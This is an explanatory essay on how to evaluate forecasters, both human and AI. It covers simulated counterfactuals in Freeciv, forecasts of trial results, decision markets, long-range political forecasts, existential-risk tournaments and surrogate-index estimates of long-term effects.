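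A further check used Claude Opus 4.5, a model outside the nine, to test whether the word "if" alone shifted the scores. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the content of the change, but the comparison does not show that it responded well. Lee and colleagues do not say which version of the game they used to score the 0.360. If they used the changed game, the model did much worse than someone who always said 50%. If they used the original game, a worse score is expected, because the model was describing a different world.

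Models' rankings on ForecastBench-Sim partly matched their rankings on ForecastBench, which uses real-world questions. Across 30 models the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. But both rankings come from ordinary forecasts, and ForecastBench has no scored counterfactuals to compare with the questions about the republic and the gold. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether skill at those questions carries over to real-world counterfactuals.

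### Long horizons and the choice of score

Some questions asked for a quantity, such as the size of a treasury, instead of a yes or no. The models gave five percentiles for each. Outcomes should fall below a model's 10th percentile one time in ten, but at horizons of 180 and 210 turns, about half of the treasury outcomes did. Treasuries in these games tend to grow and then collapse, and the models gave too little probability to the collapse.

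More capable models did not reliably do better on such questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) scored the answers of 28 models with a rule that in effect sums the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalises forecasts more heavily the further they miss. The more capable models tended to score better at 30 turns (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). They still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

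The more capable models detected growth and raised their 90th percentiles to allow for more of it. This helped when growth continued, but made their forecasts worse in the more common cases where it didn't. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics that spread exponentially until a public-health measure slowed them, and in American measles records from 1928 to 1962. The pattern disappeared in simulated series that grew in a straight line before falling. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. A minister choosing an adviser on epidemics could still pick a different one depending on whether the candidates were tested with "will cases exceed 10,000?" or "how many cases will there be?"

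### One run is a single draw

Freeciv involves chance, so the same version of a game can end differently each time it is run. Suppose 500 extra gold raises the chance that a civilisation survives from 50% to 60%. If researchers run each version once, independently, the civilisation will survive only with the gold 30% of the time. It will survive only without the gold 20% of the time, and the gold will then appear to have done harm. In the remaining 50% of cases, both runs will end the same way, as if the gold made no difference.

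Running each version many times would show roughly how likely the event is under each. With 1,000 runs of each, the estimated effect would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the true 10. Lee and colleagues propose this as an extension, with forecasts scored against how often the event occurred across runs. Under that scoring, a forecaster who correctly said 60% would have an error of almost zero. Scored against a single run, the same forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

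Researchers have applied the same idea to policy. *Replication Materials for “The simulation manifesto”* describes projects that simulated many possible pasts and futures, so that the actual course of events could count as one sample among them. These simulations can only be as good as their model of the world, whereas a game's program sets the actual rules of its world.

### Hiding the result of a real experiment

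A randomised trial also shows both outcomes, though in two similar groups rather than in the same people. Researchers can therefore test anyone who says they can estimate an effect without a trial. They withhold the trial's result until that person has given an estimate, then compare the two.

The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic test of this kind in 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews the work that followed. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work demonstration gave up to a year of job training to randomly chosen people with very poor employment prospects. The trial showed that training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

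LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and looked for substitutes in two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have to. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. He tried the standard statistical methods for adjusting for such differences. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, implying that training had reduced earnings. Tests of how well each method fitted the data did little to identify the ones that came close to the truth.

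In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got close to the trial result for a subset of the men by using an extra year of earnings records and comparing trainees only with survey members who resembled them. Imbens and Xu found that a range of modern methods now give similar answers on these data, provided the groups are comparable. They also used the methods to estimate the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before it took place. The right answer is zero, but the methods generally failed this check, so their agreement was not evidence that they had removed the bias. An adviser can run the same check when there is no trial.

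### AI forecasts of trials

AI models can attempt LaLonde's task from a description of the experiment alone. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are exaggerated, so a forecaster who doubled every true effect would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

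Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured the size of the errors. The models based their forecasts on plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. To guard against leakage, in which a model has already seen the answer, Vivalt used only results that became public after each model's knowledge cut-off. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts covering 21 papers. The table gives errors in standard deviations so that outcomes as different as income and test scores can be compared. The last column gives more weight to large errors.

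| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

Predicting no effect every time would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and the model cut that by almost half. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trials, and correcting for this where the papers gave enough detail reduced the error to 0.015. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models Vivalt tested, the ranges contained between 75% and 83%, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. This is much better than the treasury forecasts in Freeciv.

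The trials in this sample were probably easier to forecast than most. AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but only about a tenth had a usable result that matched the question closely enough. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, got much poorer results from older and smaller models. They tried to reproduce two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana, by simulating each participant. In the part of the Swedish trial held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The estimates from four models trained on related studies were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o's estimate was 4.2, but this matched the published figure for the whole trial,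 which may have been in its training data.

The models looked much better after training on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's own participants. They reproduced the vaccination rate in each group and, in Sweden, gave a fair idea of which people would get vaccinated. But the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points in the pilot, and models trained on it alone predicted increases of between 1.6 and 2.8 points. Across all the Swedish treatments, these models' errors were no smaller than those of a forecast of no effect, and the trial was too small to distinguish between the models' forecast and that one.

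Ordinary scoring can miss this failure because treatment effects are often small compared with the differences between people. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. A forecaster can therefore predict well who will get vaccinated while knowing almost nothing about whether paying people helps, which is what advice on payment depends on.

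Human forecasters can take the same test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* evaluates forecasts of a trial that tested whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

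### When the decision itself is evidence

A minister who can't run a trial might instead ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely more than 1,000 malaria deaths are this season if she buys nets, and how likely if she doesn't. Each season tests one of the two forecasts, so both build up a record over many seasons. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on both and still mislead her.

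Suppose half of all seasons are bad, and the minister's own warning signs lead her to buy nets in 90% of bad seasons and 10% of mild ones. The first two rows of this table are assumptions, and the others follow from them.

| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | With nets | Without nets |
|---|---|---|
| In a bad season | 60% | 80% |
| In a mild season | 10% | 20% |
| In the seasons when she makes that choice | 55% | 26% |
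| If somebody imposed that choice in every season | 35% | 50% |

Nets help in every season, and imposing them would cut the chance from 50% to 35%. But nine out of ten seasons in which she buys them are bad, so the chance given a purchase is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%. Without a purchase it is only 26%. Both figures are correct for the question she asked, but they make nets look deadly. She needs the chance if the action is imposed, whatever the season. Lee and colleagues separate the two questions in ForecastBench-Sim by editing the game to impose the republic or the gold.

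Decision markets have the same problem. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 55 cents suggests a probability of about 55%. A decision market has a separate contract for each option and refunds trades on the options that nobody chooses. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, with voters choosing the goals and traders judging which policies would achieve them. But because of the refunds, traders in the "with nets" market care only about seasons in which the minister buys nets, so the price settles near 55 cents instead of 35. Even if she promised to follow the prices and ignore her own warning signs, early traders would still have to allow for later news that might affect the decision.

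### Leaving some decisions to chance

The minister could separate her decision from the season by announcing that in one season out of ten, chosen at random, she will flip a coin to decide whether to buy nets, and that only trades in those seasons will count. Bad seasons would then be equally common with and without nets, and the prices should move towards 35 and 50 cents.

Deciding a season by lottery is worse for the people who live through it. In a bad season, the chance of more than 1,000 deaths is 62% under the minister's usual policy and 70% under a coin toss. In mild seasons, the coin toss would lead her to spend money more often on nets that do less good. A smaller lottery would do less harm but produce fewer tests.

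Randomising can also discourage an adviser from lying to avoid a test, but the scoring has to allow for how rare the tests are. Take the adviser who privately thinks the charity is 95% likely to step in, but wants the minister to buy the nets. Suppose she follows his advice 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. If he honestly says 95%, she turns the nets down 95% of the time, and the charity's response then tests his forecast. If he says 20%, she turns them down only 5% of the time. His expected Brier score when somebody tests the forecast is 0.0475 for honesty and 0.61 for the lie. Counting untested forecasts as zero, the averages are

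honest: 0.95 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.045

lie: 0.05 × 0.61 ≈ 0.031.

Lower scores are better, so an adviser still does better by lying. Dividing each score by the probability of the test fixes this. If a forecast had only a 5% chance of being tested, its score is multiplied by 20. Honesty then has an expected score of 0.0475, far better than the 0.61 for lying. The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to build decision markets on this principle. These markets require every available option to have some chance of being taken, including ones that look terrible. The less often the minister is willing to take a bad option, the larger the multiplier becomes, and the more an adviser's reward depends on a few unlikely tests.

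### From repeated tests to a single decision

The results of these tests apply best to decisions that resemble the test cases. An adviser who has accurately forecast many trials of bed nets deserves some trust about what nets will do in a new district. The charity's choice is harder to judge from tests in Freeciv, which has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that follow set routines, because the members of a charity's board may change their minds after a phone call from the minister.

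Historical questions can be even harder to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run large forecasting tournaments, gave a class on counterfactual history, subtitled "The Elusive Control Groups in Policy Debates", in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later formed a team for an IARPA tournament on counterfactual forecasting. One question that interested them, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, was what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl. A simulation can reward people for looking at comparable cases and allowing for a wide range of outcomes, and those habits seem useful here too. But it can't show that someone has chosen the right comparable cases for 1930s Germany.

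Poor results may be more informative than good ones. If the true outcome falls below an adviser's 10th percentile half the time in a game with a full written record, the minister has reason to widen that adviser's ranges on real decisions, where the evidence is usually thinner. A good result, though, may depend on regularities in the game that the real case lacks. For the nets, she could look up how often similar charities stepped in after other governments declined to pay, and an adviser with a strong record could help her interpret the figures. It would still take judgement to decide whether this board would have done the same.

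## How accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead

The minister's case for preschools depends on earnings 36 years ahead, a delay that makes it very hard for an adviser to learn from mistakes. A weather forecaster sees hundreds of outcomes a year and can correct a bad habit within a season, while someone who starts making 36-year forecasts at thirty sees the first result at sixty-six.

Making many forecasts at once helps less than one might expect, because a single event can affect many of them. If an adviser forecast the earnings of a thousand children, one long recession would make most of those forecasts wrong in the same direction.

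Small errors also grow with the horizon. If the adviser expects wages to rise by 2% a year and they rise by 3%, wages will be about 1% above the forecast after one year and 42% above it after 36. Errors that vary from year to year partly cancel out. If growth typically misses the forecast by one percentage point a year, independently and in either direction, the typical total error after 36 years is only about 6%, because such errors grow with the square root of time. Persistent errors are therefore the most damaging, and an adviser who gets no feedback is likely to keep making them.

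### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

One way to test long-range forecasting without a long wait is to check forecasts that people made decades ago. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes trying this and learning very little.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and the true level was about 370. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if suitable statistics are no longer available. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources available later disagreed substantially, and one counted only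 people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few exercises recorded what a simple rule would have predicted, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check the forecasts, which suggests the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

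Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study that set out to grade at least 400 old forecasts. The study treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd grades. One forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

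He thought Philip Tetlock's work came closest to a proper test. In the 1980s and 1990s, Tetlock collected precise probabilities from political experts, including some forecasts 25 years ahead that could be checked by 2022.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away.

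The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, since such changes are uncommon but often have visible causes. They counted people as experts if they reported having specialised in the topic or written about it. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule gives every case a 0% chance of change. The "true frequency" rule instead uses the share of cases that eventually changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

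| Topic and horizon | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

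Across all three horizons, experts averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons and non-experts averaged 0.057. On borders and secession, experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which also worsens the no-change rule's scores. A measure that avoids this problem is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability of change to a case that changed than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that the figure for nuclear experts falls only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the figure for non-experts falls from 93% to 89%. For forecasts about borders, it falls from 86% to 75%, with experts and non-experts doing about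 equally well.

The experts were better than the non-experts at picking out the countries that later tested weapons. Their average 25-year forecasts were 71% for Pakistan, 72% for North Korea and 75% for India, while non-experts gave all three between 51% and 54%. Experts also gave lower probabilities to some countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (6%, compared with the non-experts' 14%). Their biggest miss was Iran, which they put at 52%.

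### How much the 25-year results can support

The study had only four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. The main statistical comparison counts the nuclear forecasts as 126 cases, from 42 questions at three horizons each. Ten came true, but Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of cases suggests.

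The answer scale was also coarse. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%, and the researchers told them to write zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding a small chance to zero makes little difference to a Brier score, but it matters a great deal for advice about rare disasters. The minister's two advisers, who put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, would both have written zero.

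Many forecasters also seemed to adjust too little for the length of the horizon. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over five years implies 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who put the five-year risk at 10% or more gave estimates for the longer periods that were too low to fit a constant yearly risk, though the nuclear experts came closest. These lower estimates could still be right if the yearly risk falls over time.

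Daniel Treisman, one of three political scientists who commented on the study, suggested that expertise helps most when events follow patterns that are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear bomb requires known technical steps, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman also pointed out that forecasting is sometimes easier over a longer horizon, as in his research on how economic development affects the spread of democracy. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that non-experts relied too heavily on the theory that threatened countries will eventually want their own bomb. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues found that the average forecasts mostly fit this idea, except for Germany and Iran.

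The third commentator, Poast, questioned the whole method of scoring. He argued in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that good theories make conditional predictions, which yes-or-no questions miss. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the major western and central European powers stayed at peace with one another. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". That goes too far, because nobody knows what would have happened if NATO had dissolved. The forecast was not proved wrong, but it is an untested counterfactual. Tetlock and colleagues agree that policymakers need to know how a risk would change under different policies, and say that forecasting research has struggled to provide this.

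The experts' lead over non-experts could have been different if history had turned out differently. They would have kept it if Iran had become a nuclear power. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the lead shrank from 0.03 to 0.02. A nuclear war could have hurt the experts' record more. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%. Because there was no nuclear war by 2022, the experts scored better on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out in the first decade, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

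The same people also forecast the chance of nuclear war over longer periods. Experts put it at 29% within 50 years and 40% within a century, and non-experts put it at 30% and 42%, so giving more weight to the people with the better record would hardly change either estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers have since looked for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term judgement in a larger group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies are hard to find. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether forecasters could persuade one another and whether their short-term accuracy was related to their long-term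 views.

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups for superforecasters and specialists, and later exchanged arguments across the two groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

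The groups disagreed sharply about the rest of the century. The table's median forecasts for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and its figures for AI come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000. In the last two rows, the experts are AI specialists.

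| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Differences of this size can change a recommendation, and some analysts already rely on the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against its dangers. It treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes but warns that the forecasts may be wrong.

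Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is several decades away.

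### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these outcomes was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecasts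 were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. On the nuclear questions in Tetlock's older study, forecasters did no better than the no-change rule at five years but clearly beat it at 25. Losing to that rule over two or three years therefore does not show that a forecaster will lose to it over decades. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

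The experts came closer on the speed of AI progress, but this is weak support for their higher estimates of AI risk. It rests on only four related questions, and the experts were further off on carbon capture. A person can also predict rapid AI progress correctly and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

### What a missing correlation means

The institute then checked whether participants with more accurate short-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The minister therefore can't settle this disagreement by listening only to the most accurate people.

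Short-term skill could still be useful over long horizons despite this result. The institute compared short-term accuracy with the size of people's risk estimates, not with the accuracy of those estimates, which nobody can measure yet. The difference matters because inaccurate forecasters may err in both directions. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 3%. Three skilled forecasters say 2%, 3% and 4%, while three unskilled ones say 0%, 3% and 6%. The skilled forecasters are closer to the truth, but both groups average 3%, so skill is uncorrelated with the size of the estimate.

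A weak relationship could also have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15, or more if fewer people answered a question. The accuracy scores come from only 38 questions, so they partly reflect luck, which would make any real correlation look smaller. The 2030 questions should give a better measure of accuracy and show whether the same people do well over eight years, but they won't show who is right about 2100.

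### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with strong human forecasters on short-term questions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The people led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The questions dated from May to August 2026 and Wilson published the results in early December, so no forecast can have been made much more than seven months ahead.

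AI forecasters have no comparable record at ten or 25 years. Researchers could test them without waiting by training models only on old text and asking them to predict what happened next. Until researchers test a given system this way, a minister who consults it about preschoolers' future earnings is in much the same position as one who consults a superforecaster.

### How long an effect lasts

Even if an action works at first, later events may cancel its effect. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which examines the view that people should choose actions mainly for their effects on the very distant future. In the model, an attempt to put the world into a lasting state, or keep it there, stops making a difference once an unrelated event ends that state or would have brought it about anyway. If these events arrive at a constant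 rate r per year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

Suppose the minister could spend her money on passing a law that requires laboratory inspections, and that the law would save 20 lives a year for as long as it made a difference. A later government might repeal it, or might have passed the same law without her. If such events arrive at a rate of 2% a year, the chance that her action still matters is 82% after ten years, 61% after 25 and 14% after a century. The expected total is

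20 / 0.02 = 1,000 lives.

That equals the number the bed nets would save if no other donor stepped in. At a rate of 1% the law would save 2,000 lives, and at 4% it would save 500.

An adviser who is unsure of the rate can't just use the average rate. Suppose 4% and 0.1% are equally likely. At their average, 2.05%, the law would save 976 lives, which would favour the nets. But the law saves 500 lives on average at the high rate and 20,000 at the low one, so its expected total is 10,250, nearly all of it from the possibility that the effect lasts for many centuries. Tarsney finds a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Uncertainty about the rate can strengthen the case for trying to influence the distant future, but on some views of the world that case then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

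Evidence about the rate would accumulate slowly. After 25 years, the chance that the law still made a difference would be 98% at the low rate and 37% at the high one, so even knowing whether it did would leave some doubt about which rate was right. The minister's successors would know if the law had been repealed, but not whether another government would have passed it if she hadn't.

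## Short-term measures as stand-ins for long-term effects

If the minister funds preschools, she could have the children's test scores within a year, but she would have to wait 36 years to learn what they earn at forty. A surrogate is an early, measurable outcome that researchers use to estimate an effect on a later one. Cancer researchers use tumour size to estimate survival, and economists use test scores to estimate earnings. Researchers can measure preschool's effect on test scores in a trial, then use the records of people who took similar tests as children to see how those scores relate to adult pay. Combining the two gives an estimate of preschool's effect on earnings decades before the children reach forty.

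### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two groups of people. For the minister, one group would be the children in a new trial, in which a lottery decides who gets a preschool place and researchers test everyone a year later. The other would be an older group with both childhood test results and adult earnings on record. It doesn't matter if nobody knows which members of the older group went to preschool. The calculation has three steps:

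1. In the older group, work out how the childhood measures predict adult earnings.
2. Use that relationship to predict adult earnings for every child in the new trial.
3. Take the average prediction for children with preschool places and subtract the average for children without them.

Let S stand for a child's early measures, X for background facts such as the parents' education, and Y for earnings at forty. Then

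index(S, X) = average Y among people in the older group with the same S and X

estimated effect = average index with preschool − average index without it.

Suppose preschool raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely children's scores vary, and each standard deviation in the older group goes with $4,000 more in yearly earnings. The predicted effect is 0.2 × $4,000, or $800 a year. With several early measures and straight-line relationships, the method calculates one such product for each measure and adds them up. The weights, such as the $4,000 here, come from the older group's records, so nobody has to guess how much reading matters compared with maths.

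### What the $800 depends on

The estimate is reliable if three assumptions hold. One, called unconfoundedness, is that the groups with and without preschool started out alike, apart from background differences that researchers can adjust for. The lottery satisfies this assumption.

Another assumption, called surrogacy, is that preschool affects earnings only through the measured surrogates. The statistician Ross Prentice gave the formal condition in 1989, which is that among children with the same early measures and background, knowing who went to preschool must not help to predict what they earn. Suppose preschool also makes some children more disruptive, and this unmeasured effect lowers average earnings at forty by $1,000 a year. The true effect is then $800 − $1,000, a loss of $200, but the method still gives a gain of $800, and a larger trial would make that estimate more precise without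 correcting it.

Surrogacy can also fail without any side effect. If parents' wealth raises both their children's test scores and their later earnings, part of the $4,000 reflects that wealth, which preschool does not change. If wealth accounts for $2,500 of it, and the records don't include wealth, the true gain is 0.2 × $1,500, or $300.

The last assumption, comparability, is that the same early measures predict the same earnings in both groups. It fails if, for example, employers now pay less for the tested skills than they paid the older group.

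Athey and colleagues prove that the data used for the estimate cannot test these assumptions. The children in the new trial have no adult earnings yet, and nobody knows who in the older group received the treatment. The method therefore replaces one untested premise, that preschool raises earnings, with untested premises about how it does so. These may be easier to judge, because teachers and psychologists know something about what preschool changes in a child.

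Measuring more short-term outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an online advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks alone would make it look successful. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal much of the problem. Teaching to the test can produce the same error in schools.

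### A check against nine years of job records

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California, which researchers had evaluated by randomised trial in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were eligible for the programme's extra services and 1,040 were not. Records covered their jobs and pay for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that time the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter.

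Athey and colleagues then set aside Riverside's later records and tried to estimate these results from the early records. Their "older group" was 13,725 people from trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares the surrogate index with the simple assumption that the average effect so far would last for the full nine years.

| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect on employment if the early effect lasted | Effect according to the surrogate index |
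|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index produced an estimate close to the true employment effect of 6.4 points, seven and a half years early. Its earnings estimate of $239 a quarter was equally close. The programme's effect faded over time, so an estimate that assumed it would last was nearly double the true effect on employment.

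This was easier than predicting earnings at age forty from a test taken at age five. The outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six already observed, which account for about 30% of the total effect on employment. The early and late measures also both concerned jobs and pay. Researchers could only learn from the full records that six quarters were enough. The estimate from one quarter was far too low, and the estimates were still rising at six quarters.

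The full records also let Athey and colleagues check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed because knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction. The comparability assumption failed because Riverside residents had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than similar people in the other counties, more than chance would explain. The estimate may have stayed accurate despite this because a gap that affects both arms of a trial equally disappears when one arm's result is subtracted from the other's.

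Without the assumptions, the early data provide very little information about the long-term effect. If surrogacy might fail to any degree, the effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. If comparability might fail instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. These ranges are limited only because an employment rate must lie between 0% and 100%. For an outcome without such limits, the data would be consistent with an effect of any size.

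### Nine trials in poorer countries

One success could be due to luck or specific to job programmes. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeats the exercise on nine randomised trials in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The treatments included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy for mothers, and the follow-ups lasted from five to 20 years.

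For each late outcome, Bernard and colleagues first calculated the real effect from the full data. They then hid the outcome, learned from the trial's control group how early measures predicted it, and used those predictions to estimate the effect again. Because the "older group" came from the same trial, comparability was much more likely to hold. They tried five prediction methods, from a single surrogate to machine learning, each with and without background facts about the participants.

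All ten versions of the surrogate index underestimated effects on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was 0.105, so the estimates were typically about half the true size. For some versions, the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations, the main one being missing surrogates. If deworming raises adult income through both schooling and social skills, but researchers measure only schooling, they miss part of the benefit. Their estimates are too low whenever the unmeasured effects are in the same direction as the measured ones.

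Their other explanation is that the models predicted outcomes too close to the average, so they understated how well people did after treatment. This is less convincing, because predictions made from partial information always vary less than real outcomes. Test scores can't be used to predict which children will later fall ill or meet a generous employer, so predicted earnings vary less than actual earnings. If such luck is equally common with and without preschool, the estimated average effect is still correct. Some machine-learning methods do shrink the estimated relationships, but ordinary regression doesn't, and it was about equally biased.

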